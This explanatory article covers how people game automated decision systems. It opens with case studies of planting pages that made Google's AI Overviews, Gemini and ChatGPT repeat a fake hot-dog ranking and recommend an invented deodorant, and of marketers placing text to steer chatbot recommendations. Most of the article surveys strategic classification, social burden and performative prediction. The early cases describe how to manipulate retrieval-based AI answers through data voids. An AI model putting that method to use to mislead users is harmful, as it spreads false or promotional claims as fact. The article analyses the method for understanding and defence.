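# How competitors and users game AI systems through ordinary channels

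## What it means to game an AI system through ordinary channels

AI systems help decide which applicants get a loan or a job interview, which web pages appear first in a search, and which products a chatbot recommends. The people who stand to gain from such a decision usually supply part of the information behind it. For example, a borrower fills in the loan form, and a shop writes its own web page. Some of them adjust this information to get the decision they want, using the same access as everybody else. This is usually called gaming. Banks, schools and tax offices dealt with it long before AI, but an automated system applies one rule to a very large number of cases, so a trick that works once will often work again.

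In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether a single article could change the answers that Google's AI and ChatGPT gave. Lily Ray had told him that it could, even if the article was published on an obscure website. Ray specializes in search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of changing web pages, or the links to them, so that they rank higher in a search engine. Germain found her claim hard to believe. As he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote a post for his personal website, which gets little traffic, about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The post said that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists, gave the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place, and ranked Germain first. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become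 the World’s Best Anything* reports that he listed his total as seven and a half hot dogs. Some of the other journalists in the ranking were invented, and the rest were real ones who had agreed to appear.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini chatbot, the AI Overviews above Google's search results, and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not, as Futurism also reported. Gizmodo acknowledged that Claude might only have been slower to pick up the page, and one test cannot rule that out. Some of the early answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain added a line to the post saying it was not satire, and the caveats went away for a while.

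Germain said in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a May 2026 On Point radio broadcast, that the false answer lasted for weeks. After he had alerted Google and published his story, other people got mixed results. Gizmodo found that the AI Overview no longer named any journalist, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed the claim as the product of one misleading or humorous source. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider wrote a rival page naming herself champion, but one of the chatbots (Germain could not remember which) still put him first. He thought this was most likely because several pages by then connected his name with hot dogs, including the BBC article that debunked the claim. When the presenter of On Point tried the question on air, Google's answer described the story as a deliberate hoax and cited Germain.

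Those corrections seem to have covered little besides hot dogs. Germain had also posted a page about traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping, and when Scientific American's interviewer searched for them during the recording, the AI Overview listed Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist. That summer, a researcher named Burke ran a more commercial version of the test. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that Burke bought a web domain for $11.25 on 2 July, spent about an hour building a three-page site for an imaginary deodorant, published one launch post and used no fake reviews. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT then recommended the deodorant over real products.

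Companies train large language models over weeks or months, so a page that shows up in answers within a day, as Germain's did, almost certainly got there through AI search rather than training. In AI search, a service retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. When the search returns only one relevant page, the answer rests on that page. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such gaps data voids, meaning questions with so few sources that the system has nothing to check them against. Hot-dog-eating journalists were a nearly perfect data void, and Google and OpenAI both replied to Germain that nobody asks about them.

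That reply is weak reassurance. About 15% of Google searches in 2025 were ones that nobody had made before, according to BGR, and sellers have a strong incentive to look for narrow questions. Germain found AI answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts that came straight from promotional material, and others that described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects. The format makes this worse because a written answer often hides its source behind a small icon, while readers of a list of links can see that a claim comes from the claimant's own site and discount it.

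### The parts of a gaming situation

Five parts of the hot-dog case recur in lending, hiring, search and trading. The *quality of interest* is what the decision should depend on, here how many hot dogs a reporter can really eat. Search companies can't observe that, but they can observe a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for it. In this case the proxy was the claims on web pages about the subject. The *decision* was whose name to put in the answer. Germain was the *strategic user*, a person or firm that chooses what to show a system with its decision in mind. Theorists model such a user as weighing the gain from a better decision against the effort or expense of the change, and Gizmodo put the effort here at about 20 minutes. The *channel* was a personal website, which anyone can set up and which search companies routinely collect and read.

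| Setting | Quality of interest | Proxy | Decision | Strategic user | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog question | Hot dogs actually eaten | Statements on web pages | Whom to name | Reporter | Personal website |
| Lending | Likelihood of repayment | Credit score | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Borrower | Accounts and application form |
| Hiring | Ability to do the job | Words in a CV, test answers | Whom to interview | Applicant | Application portal |
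| Web search | Usefulness to the reader | Links and page text | Order of results | Site owner | Public web pages |
| Trading | Real supply and demand | Orders waiting on an exchange | Whether to buy or sell | Rival trader | Orders on the exchange |

Gaming a system differs from attacking it in the channel used. An intruder uses a stolen password or a software flaw to reach something closed to the public. A data thief copies records, and a saboteur with access to the model can alter its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Germain did none of this, and the software at Google and OpenAI ran as built. Google's spam policies also list hacked content, which someone places on a site without permission by exploiting a security weakness, separately from practices such as buying links or stuffing a page with keywords, although all of these may be meant to improve a site's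 ranking.

A company can close a security hole without taking anything away from legitimate customers. But if its service depends on reading the public's web pages, it can't stop reading them, just as a bank can't stop reading application forms. Both can only check what they read more strictly, and they will then reject some honest pages and applicants too.

### Gaming, improvement and two related ideas

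*Gaming* means changing the proxy to get a better decision without a matching change in the underlying quality. A restaurant owner who has friends post five-star reviews is gaming, because the food is no better than before. *Improvement* means earning the better decision by changing the quality itself, as when the owner hires a better cook and the reviews climb because diners like the food. Germain could have done this too. Scientific American's interviewer suggested that he hold the South Dakota contest for real, and he agreed that this would make reality match what the chatbots said.

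In commerce the two are harder to tell apart. PPC Land (2026), reporting on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the marketing firm First Page Sage places praise for a client on at least ten websites, most of them belonging to its other clients. The phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" on various company blogs can be enough to put a hot tub maker at the top of ChatGPT's answer. This work is called generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing or placing text so that AI systems mention, cite or recommend something more often. Aleyda Solis, who founded a search and AI optimization agency, complained that the investigation had overlooked the difference between brands that deserve to appear in an answer and brands that do not.

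Solis is right that the difference matters to the customer. If the tub is the best one for sciatica, the planted phrase leads to a correct recommendation. But the phrase isn't evidence that the tub is the best, because the maker of a bad tub could buy the same phrase from the same firm.

Some changes to a proxy even make it more accurate. Suppose search software cannot read a good clinic's website, and somebody repairs the site. This is gaming by the strict definition, because the doctors are no better than before, but patients now get a better answer. Calling a change gaming means only that it altered the proxy without altering the quality the proxy stands for. Whether the change harms anyone varies a good deal from one setting to another.

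A system can also go wrong when nobody is trying to fool it. *Distribution shift* occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. For example, a navigation app built on term-time traffic will misjudge journeys in the school holidays. The holiday drivers gain nothing from the app's errors, and the problem mostly goes away once its engineers add holiday data. Gaming also causes distribution shift, since gamed pages and forms differ from earlier ones, but the people responsible benefit from the errors, so they watch the repair and look for a way around it. On the day Google rewrote its rules to cover tricks like the hot-dog page, Germain found somebody else using the same trick.

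*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once people gain by scoring well on it. For example, a call centre might pay its staff by the number of calls they finish. Staff could then learn to cut off callers with difficult problems, which would raise the count but make it a worse guide to how many customers got help.

Google's original search engine treated a link to a web page as a sign that somebody had found the page useful, which worked well as long as people weren't linking to influence search results. In the 2000s, pranksters began to do so, a practice that became known as Google bombing. They linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on so many sites that the page came up for anyone who searched for the phrase, according to Fortune (2024), and they made "liar" lead to a page about Tony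 Blair. They did this without breaking into any system, using only the kind of links any site owner may create. Google adjusted its algorithm in 2007 to stop the practice.

### Where the law draws the line

Much gaming of AI systems is legal, but an act can be illegal even when it uses only ordinary access. It helps to sort the conduct into three classes.

Much of this gaming is lawful and accepted. Applicants reword a CV to match the advertisement, and borrowers pay down a credit card shortly before applying for a mortgage. Google accepts paid links if the page's code marks them as sponsored or as links that the search engine should give no weight.

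Other conduct is lawful but breaks a platform's rules. Google's spam policies prohibit buying the same paid link without the label to raise a page's ranking. They also prohibit text that a site owner hides from human visitors but leaves visible to the search engine. Since 15 May 2026, PPC Land reported, the policies have expressly covered attempts to manipulate AI answers. A site that breaks these rules may drop in Google's results or disappear from them, which can ruin a business that depends on search traffic. The platform imposes this penalty itself, without a court or a fine, and can apply it only on its own services.

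Some conduct is unlawful even though it needs only ordinary access. A borrower who knowingly lies to a bank about income may commit a crime using only the application form. Android Authority, relaying a report in The Guardian, describes cloned online shops that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. One imitated Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that had stopped trading as a separate business in January 2026 while customers were still looking for its site. The fraudsters needed a convincing web page and a chatbot that would lead people to it. Buyers lost their money and exposed their card details.

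The content of a page can move it from one class to another. Germain's page deceived people about something trivial, an invented championship, and the real colleagues it named had consented. A supplement seller who uses the same method to deny a known side effect may be breaking consumer-protection law as well as Google's policies.

Spoofing is placing orders on an exchange while intending to cancel them, so that other traders, many of them algorithms, misread supply or demand. These orders enter the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, by the same route as everyone else's. The spoofer needs only a trading account, and the exchange's computers work normally throughout. Spoofing therefore works like the hot-dog page, since both feed a false signal through a channel open to any user. It is illegal in the United States and many other countries because the trader intends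 to cancel, though a single order looks the same with or without that intention.

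## How people respond to a scoring rule

A lender that expects applicants to adjust their forms can allow for this when it decides whom to accept. Strategic classification is the theory of decision rules for people who can change their features (the facts about them that the rule uses) by spending money or effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory the form that most later work builds on. The paper begins with a school that might choose pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

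The model is a game with two moves. The designer, here the school, publishes a rule f and commits to it. For a person with features x, f(x) is 1 if the rule accepts the person and 0 if it does not. Each user then sees the rule and may change x to some other x′, at a cost c(x, x′). The user picks the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

This choice is the user's *best response*. Somebody whom the rule already accepts has no reason to move. Somebody it rejects will look for the cheapest x′ that it accepts, and will move there if the cost is less than the value of acceptance, which is 1. (Hardt and colleagues count a rejection as −1, so their users will pay up to 2, but the reasoning is the same.)

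In this model, responding to the rule changes only how the rule scores a person, so every response is gaming and the designer wants its decisions to match people's original quality. The designer also works out how people will respond before publishing the rule, unlike a designer who keeps retraining a rule on data people have already gamed.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores every applicant, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants at or above 0.5 are qualified, meaning they would repay. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score by d costs 2.5d. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.4.

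A cutoff of 0.5 would sort the applicants perfectly if nobody responded to it. But everyone between 0.1 and 0.5 finds it worthwhile to move up to 0.5, so the lender wrongly accepts 40% of all applicants.

The lender can restore its accuracy by moving the cutoff to 0.9. Applicants who start at 0.5 can just afford to raise their scores that far, and those who start lower can't. The rule now accepts exactly the qualified applicants. However, those who start between 0.5 and 0.9 have to pay to raise their scores, which they wouldn't need to do if the lender could judge them on their original scores.

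### When a designer can find the best rule

The cutoff of 0.9 was easy to find because there was a single score with a simple cost. Real applicants have many features, and they can change several at once. Hardt and colleagues showed that the problem stays manageable if the cost is *separable*, which means that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a price to every possible set of features. Increasing the number of books in a home from 50 to 100 then costs the price of the extra books, and reducing it from 100 to 50 costs nothing. The lending example is also separable, with a price of 2.5 times the score.

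A user who faces such costs cares only about the lowest-priced set of features that the rule accepts. The price of that set determines who gets in, however complicated the rule is. The designer can therefore replace the rule with a cutoff on price that accepts the same people, so there is only one number to find. The algorithm takes a sample of people whose true quality is known and calculates the highest price that each of them could reach. It tries those prices as cutoffs, counts the mistakes each would cause after everybody has responded, and keeps the one that causes the fewest.

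With enough examples, this rule comes as close as the designer likes to the best accuracy any rule can achieve against gaming. The number of examples and the computing time stay moderate even when the real pattern of quality is too intricate for any efficient algorithm to learn, because people's moves blur the fine detail anyway.

This approach has two practical limits. The best achievable accuracy may still be poor, since no cutoff on books will help a school if every family can afford an attic full of them. And when the money or effort needed is a linear function of the changes people make, the resulting rule weights each feature by how hard it is to change, regardless of how well it predicts quality. An excellent predictor that is very easy to change therefore gets almost no weight.

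Hardt and colleagues proved that, for costs in general, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. This holds even if the designer knows everybody's true quality and the costs behave like distances, with the same cost in both directions and no savings from a detour. The proof constructs a population in which some changes to a person's features are barely worth their cost and others are barely not. Accepting a set of features then also lets in everyone who can reach it, qualified or not, and choosing which sets to accept becomes as hard as deciding whether a long logical formula can be true.

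This is a worst-case result about near-perfect rules, so it doesn't rule out doing reasonably well on ordinary data. In an intermediate case, where people can choose the lowest-cost of k routes, each with a separable cost, a version of the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. About half of the tips were spam. They used their own judgment to set how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a tip. Removing a web link loses a spammer a lot, because the message no longer serves its purpose, while changing the number of words loses very little. Once spammers gamed even slightly, the method's rule was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. It stayed more accurate when the assumed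 losses were somewhat wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' responses with their model, and no real spammer saw the rule or tried to beat it. The experiment therefore tests how well the method handles errors in the assumed losses, but leaves open whether people behave as the model predicts.

### Who pays for the defence

The higher cutoff in the lending example protects the lender at the applicants' expense. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures that expense as the *social burden*, the average cost a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. The burden rises from zero at a cutoff of 0.5 to 0.4, or 40% of what the loan is worth, at a cutoff of 0.9.

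Applicants spend an average of 0.2 per person across the population at both 0.5 and 0.9. Unqualified applicants do all the spending at 0.5, and qualified applicants do all of it at 0.9.

Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. As long as it always takes more effort or money to look more likely to be qualified, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the naive cutoff also imposes a larger burden. Earlier work had mostly chosen the most accurate rule, which is also the most burdensome one worth considering. In the example, a cutoff of 0.7 would remove half of the lender's mistakes while imposing a quarter of the full burden. Milli and colleagues expect that many institutions should choose a rule between the naive cutoff and the most accurate one. They give the example of an aid agency after a disaster, which must not waste supplies on people who game its criteria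 but should not impose onerous requirements on victims either.

The burden also falls unevenly when some people can change their features more easily than others. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same spread of scores but must spend 5d to raise a score by d. Its members can raise their scores by at most 0.2. At a cutoff of 0.9, those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 are qualified but can't get in. They make up 40% of the group's qualified members.

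| Cutoff | Low-cost group: wrongly accepted | Low-cost group: burden | High-cost group: wrongly accepted | High-cost group: wrongly rejected | High-cost group: burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 20% | 0.8 |

*Percentages are shares of the whole group. The burden is the average over its qualified members, where a loan is worth 1.*

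A cutoff of 0.7 would be perfect for the group that finds the score harder to game, and 0.9 would be perfect for the group that finds it easier. A lender often can't use both, since the law may forbid separate standards for groups defined by traits such as race. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) showed that the only mistakes any sensible single cutoff makes are wrongly accepting members of the group that can game the score more easily and wrongly rejecting members of the other group.

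With evenly spread scores, linear costs and groups of equal size, every cutoff between 0.7 and 0.9 produces the same total number of mistakes, so a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to another. It could pick 0.7 and spare the high-cost group at no loss to itself, provided a bad loan costs it no more than turning away a good one.

Hu and colleagues found cases where helping the disadvantaged group to compete backfires. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 0.7 and then offers to pay half of the high-cost group's expenses. Both groups now face the same cost, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 0.9 and make no mistakes. A member of the high-cost group who starts at 0.6 used to pay 0.5 to reach the cutoff and now pays 0.75, even after the subsidy. The lender gains, but nobody in either group is better off, and most of those who get loans pay more for them.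 Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, not that subsidies usually do harm, and a lender could avoid the problem by promising not to change the cutoff.

Milli and colleagues looked for the same kind of inequality in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher cutoff therefore puts a larger burden on creditworthy black borrowers, even if a point is equally hard for everybody to gain, and the gap between the groups widens as the cutoff rises. The analysis uses real scores but assumes how hard it is to gain a point, so it shows which group bears more of the burden but not how much more. A field experiment in Kenya measured how hard it is for real people to change their features, which none of these papers did.

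### Gaming and improvement in causal terms

All of these results assume that people's qualifications stay the same when they change their scores. If a higher score instead made an applicant more likely to repay, those who climbed from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example would have become qualified. Good borrowers would then make up 90% of all applicants instead of 50%, and the simple cutoff of 0.5 would accept all of them without a mistake.

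Someone who changes their behaviour to suit a scoring rule is improving if the new behaviour causes the quality the rule is meant to measure, and gaming the rule if it doesn't. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If programmers contribute because they are already skilled, an applicant who starts contributing to please the company looks better without being better. But if contributing makes people more skilled, the same applicant has improved.

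Miller and colleagues turn this into a test of the rule itself. They compare people's average quality after everyone has responded to the rule with what it would have been if nobody had responded. If average quality is higher when people respond, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because the test uses averages, many people may still be gaming a rule that passes.

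The company may not be able to tell from its records which case it is in, because skill and contributions go together in both. Miller and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. Anyone with a dependable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also use it to discover which features cause which, so designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out causes. The proof holds even if people respond only roughly in their own interest. In practice, the company would need an experiment or solid outside knowledge about how people become good programmers.

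A scoring rule doesn't have to use only features that cause quality, though that would be safer. A score on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but a company that rewards high scores can encourage improvement if practice is the easiest way to raise them.

Miller and colleagues give a small model of this, in which practice raises skill, skill raises the test score, and the company looks only at the score. For example, suppose it takes 1 unit of effort to raise the score by a point through tricks alone, but only 0.5 units to raise both practice and the score by a point. Applicants then do best to practise, and their skill rises by a full point. If practice didn't make a higher score easier to get, they would skip it and work only on the score.

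A scoring rule can reward improvement when the easiest way to satisfy it is to do something that raises quality, but the easiest way can change. For example, a test that rewards practice might stop doing so once somebody publishes the answers, because memorizing them takes less effort than practicing.

### Keeping the rule secret

The lender needed its cutoff of 0.9 only because applicants knew the rule. If they knew nothing about it and did not try to guess it, a cutoff of 0.5 would be perfectly accurate without burdening anyone. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, and many credit-scoring companies keep their formulas private.

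Hardt and colleagues doubted that a scoring rule would stay secret, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from who gets accepted. In Germany, people donated their own credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit-scoring company. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) therefore studied partial secrecy, where the designer doesn't publish a rule built to withstand gaming, but users estimate it from the results of people they know. The researchers call the loss of accuracy, compared with publishing the same rule, the *price of opacity*.

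Small errors in people's estimates can have large effects. Suppose the lender keeps its cutoff of 0.9 secret and everybody believes it is 0.85. Only 5% of applicants have scores between the two figures, so the estimate looks good. But applicants who raise their scores will stop at 0.85, and those already above it will see no need to move. The lender ends up rejecting every qualified applicant who started below 0.9, which is 40% of the population, including many who raised their scores for no benefit.

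Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone believed the cutoff was 0.95, only the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.55 would give up, although others would raise their scores more than they had to. Cautious applicants might therefore aim high.

Ghalme and colleagues tested how keeping a scoring rule secret affects its accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to one another. They simulated borrowers who inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results and then adjusted six features, such as how much of their credit card limit they used. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw only a few results, and still lowered it by about 4 points when each saw 4,096.

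The harm to borrowers was greater. With small samples, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified borrowers whom a published rule would have accepted. Ghalme and colleagues could follow individual cases because part of the data recorded who was connected to whom on the platform. One borrower would have got a loan by reporting honestly, but nearly all of that person's contacts had been refused. This gave the borrower a misleading picture of the rule, and the changes they made in response led to a refusal. People with few or unrepresentative contacts are the most likely to be misled in this way.

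The evidence against secrecy has limits, though. The responses were simulated, and borrowers counted as "qualified" if Prosper's own risk grade was good, but that grade is a prediction and may not match whether they repaid. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a case where secrecy made the rule more accurate, and continued to do so as users saw more results. They compare hidden and published versions of a rule that already accounts for gaming. A lender with a simple rule that few people have tried to work out could still lose a lot by publishing it.

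### Adding chance to the decision

A designer can also publish a rule and leave part of the outcome to chance. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, studied rules in which the probability of acceptance rises gradually with the score. If the probability rises no faster than the effort or expense of raising the score, gaming is not worthwhile.

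In the lending example, the probability of approval could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.3 to 1 at a score of 0.7. Raising a score by 0.1 within that range would then add 25 percentage points to an applicant's chances, which is worth 0.25, but would also cost 0.25. Applicants gain nothing by changing their scores, so they all report honestly. The lender gets 10% of its decisions wrong, half of them loans to unqualified applicants and half refusals of qualified ones.

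The cutoff of 0.9 produced no errors, but it cost qualified applicants an average of 0.2 per member of the population. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus this cost, which gives 0.8 for the cutoff and 0.9 for the gradual rule. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, there is always a most efficient rule under which nobody moves.

Chance can also improve accuracy when everybody can reach the top of the scale. Braverman and Garg give an example with only two possible scores. The half of the population with the higher score is qualified, and the rest can spend 0.5 to reach that score. Every fixed rule gets half of its decisions wrong because it can't tell the two halves apart after they respond. A rule that always accepts the higher score and accepts the lower one half of the time removes the reason to seek a higher score, and it is right 75% of the time.

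*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extended the argument to rules with any number of features. The best random rule can never be less accurate than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a random rule with all its probability on one rule. According to the paper, the best random rule should be strictly more accurate when the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that people can't game with the same change. If the designer randomly picks one of the two for each applicant, the applicant has to guess which one to prepare for.

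Randomness is hard to defend and hard to stick to. In the lending example, an applicant at 0.5 is qualified but has an even chance of being refused while someone with an identical file gets the loan. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes.

Even where the law allows a random rule, it is hard for a lender to commit to one. Once everybody reports honestly, the lender knows the true scores and could make perfect decisions with a plain cutoff of 0.5. If applicants expect it to switch to that cutoff, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg proved that every random rule that beats the best fixed rule on accuracy has this weakness. The problem is worse when many institutions judge the same people, as universities do, because each has little effect on how applicants behave and so has little reason to keep its promise.

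Braverman and Garg's alternative is to make the information noisier, for instance by restricting what the institution may see, so that it never receives the precise scores it would be tempted to use. In some of their examples, this raised accuracy and gave equal treatment to two groups with different costs, but these were constructed cases with a single score.

### People who don't know the rule or don't respond

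In the model, users know the rule exactly and always make the best possible change. Milli and colleagues considered this a strong assumption and defined the social burden so that it would not depend on that assumption. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Such knowledge spreads slowly and reaches some people long before others.

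A designer who overestimates gaming can set the cutoff too high and reject many qualified people. In the lender example, suppose only a quarter of the applicants who would gain by raising their scores do so. A cutoff of 0.5 then wrongly accepts 10% of the population. A cutoff of 0.9 wrongly rejects 30%, because three quarters of the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.9 don't raise their scores. The higher cutoff is more accurate only when more than half respond; with fewer, it mostly penalizes people for being honest or badly informed.

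Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution start with the cutoff it would use if no one adapted to the rule, then raise it gradually as people learn to adapt. The share of applicants who adapt may grow faster now that they can ask a language model what to change.

Some recent theory assumes that users only partly know the rule. In a 2024 model by Cohen and colleagues, which Geary and Gouk summarize, users hold beliefs about which of several rules is in force. The designer can make its decisions more accurate by adjusting how much it tells them, from nothing to the full rule. The designer would have to do this carefully because, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* shows, people who are slightly wrong about a rule can do worse than people who ignore it.

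*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) does not assume that people can foresee what a change will do for them. It includes a numerical illustration with two groups, one of which has fewer qualified members. The decision-maker sharply reduced both manipulation and unfairness by adjusting the weight it gave to different outcomes, and lost only a little of its own benefit. The parameters were chosen for the illustration, so a lender would need to learn how its own applicants behave before copying the adjustment.

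## What happens when the model is retrained on gamed data

The designer in the one-round model predicts how people will respond before publishing a rule. Companies more often wait until a model's decisions get worse and then retrain it on recent data. Retraining is usually enough when the data shift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a general rise in wages.

Gaming is harder to repair than random drift. When applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, a given score no longer indicates the same chance of repayment as it did in the training data. Random drift would spread its changes across the whole range of scores, but gaming concentrates the misleading scores among applicants who can just turn a refusal into a loan, where they do the most damage.

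The shift in the data also depends on the model itself. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) separates the changes a model causes from those that would have happened anyway. A new lending model has no effect on wages, but it gives applicants a new rule to game.

### The retraining loop

The lender from the last section has applicants whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those at 0.5 or above would repay, and nobody will raise a score by more than 0.4. In this example, the lender sets its cutoff to the nearest 0.01, retrains once a year, and gets new applicants with the same spread of scores each year.

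A lender starts with a cutoff of 0.5, and every applicant between 0.1 and 0.5 moves up to exactly 0.5. By the end of the year, the borrowers at 0.5 have defaulted and those above it have repaid. The cutoff that best fits the lender's records is now 0.51, so the lender adopts it. Next year's applicants between 0.11 and 0.51 then move up to 0.51, most of them default, and the lender raises the cutoff again.

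Each increase adds a few good borrowers to the crowd at the cutoff and shuts out a few bad ones. After about 20 years the cutoff reaches 0.7, where half of the crowd repays, and the records no longer give the lender a reason to raise it further. The lender still wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants, although a cutoff of 0.9 would make no mistakes. Retraining doesn't find that cutoff because the records show only who turned up at 0.7, not that the good borrowers in the crowd would move up to meet a higher cutoff while the worst of the bad ones would drop out.

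When a model uses several features, retraining also changes which one people game. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each person spends a fixed budget entirely on the feature that adds the most to their score per unit spent. Its example is a university whose old records show that students do better if their parents drove an expensive car to the visit day. Suppose the admissions formula gives 6 points for such a car and 8 points for better school grades. Renting the car uses 1 unit of a family's budget, and the work needed for better grades uses 2. The car adds 6 points per unit and the grades only 4, so families rent cars.

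Once many families have done so, cars are a poor predictor of who will succeed, and retraining cuts their weight to, say, 2 points. Improving grades then raises an applicant's score more for the same effort, so families turn to grades. If the extra schoolwork also helps students at university, grades will keep their weight. Bechavod and colleagues proved that a university that periodically refits its formula to all its past data can learn the true effect of every feature this way, given enough applicants and a suitable way of choosing between formulas that fit equally well. The families' attempts to get in take the place of an experiment the university would otherwise have had to run.

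However, this result holds only if people really change what the feature measures. A student who cheats in an exam gets the grade without the knowledge, so the retrained model would give grades less weight, as it did with cars, even though knowledge matters at university. Students would then shift their effort to whichever feature the model relied on next.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why a gamed feature loses weight. People differ in how well they game, so a high score may come from quality or from skill at gaming, and the score alone doesn't show which. If everyone were equally good at gaming, all scores would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract the increase. Putting more weight on the score increases the incentive to game it, which makes the score less informative.

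In the paper's example, a score should get a weight of 1 when nobody games it, and a weight of 0.7 once people have responded to a weight of 0.7. If skill at gaming is unrelated to quality, these two figures determine the weight after each round of retraining. It falls from 1 to 0.53, rises to 0.80, falls to 0.64 and rises to 0.74, in ever smaller swings around 0.7. When the weight is low, few people game the score, so it looks trustworthy in the next round of data. The designer then raises the weight, which makes gaming worthwhile again.

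### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put such loops into one general theory. A prediction is performative if deploying the model changes the data it will later see. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after people have responded to that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, meaning the size of the model's error on a case Z, then the model's average loss in use is

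PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Retraining ignores the second role. It takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and picks the parameters that would have done best on them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower average loss once people have responded to it. In the lender example, a cutoff of 0.7 is stable and a cutoff of 0.9 is optimal.

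Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly the data respond to the model's predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Suppose a video's average watch time, in minutes, is 10 plus 0.5 times the last prediction. If the site starts by predicting 0, people watch for 10 minutes on average, so the retrained model predicts 10. The average then rises to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 over the next three rounds. The predictions approach 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and each round halves the remaining distance.

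With a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions go 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. The equation still has a solution, at −50, but each round moves the predictions further from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data move when the parameters change. The data move by at most ε times the change in the parameters, measured as the average distance the data points would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one. γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and when it is larger, the best model shifts less as the data change. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, as in the video example, γ and β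 are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The factor 0.5 meets this condition, but 1.2 doesn't.

For each part of the condition, Perdomo and colleagues also found a case where retraining fails without it. They then simulated a lender using the records of 18,357 real borrowers, who could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when these features were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy to change. A method that adjusts the model by one small step per round also settled when the features were hard to change, even though none of the settings met the stricter condition under which it is proven to settle. The conditions are therefore somewhat stricter than necessary, at least for simulated borrowers who follow a formula.

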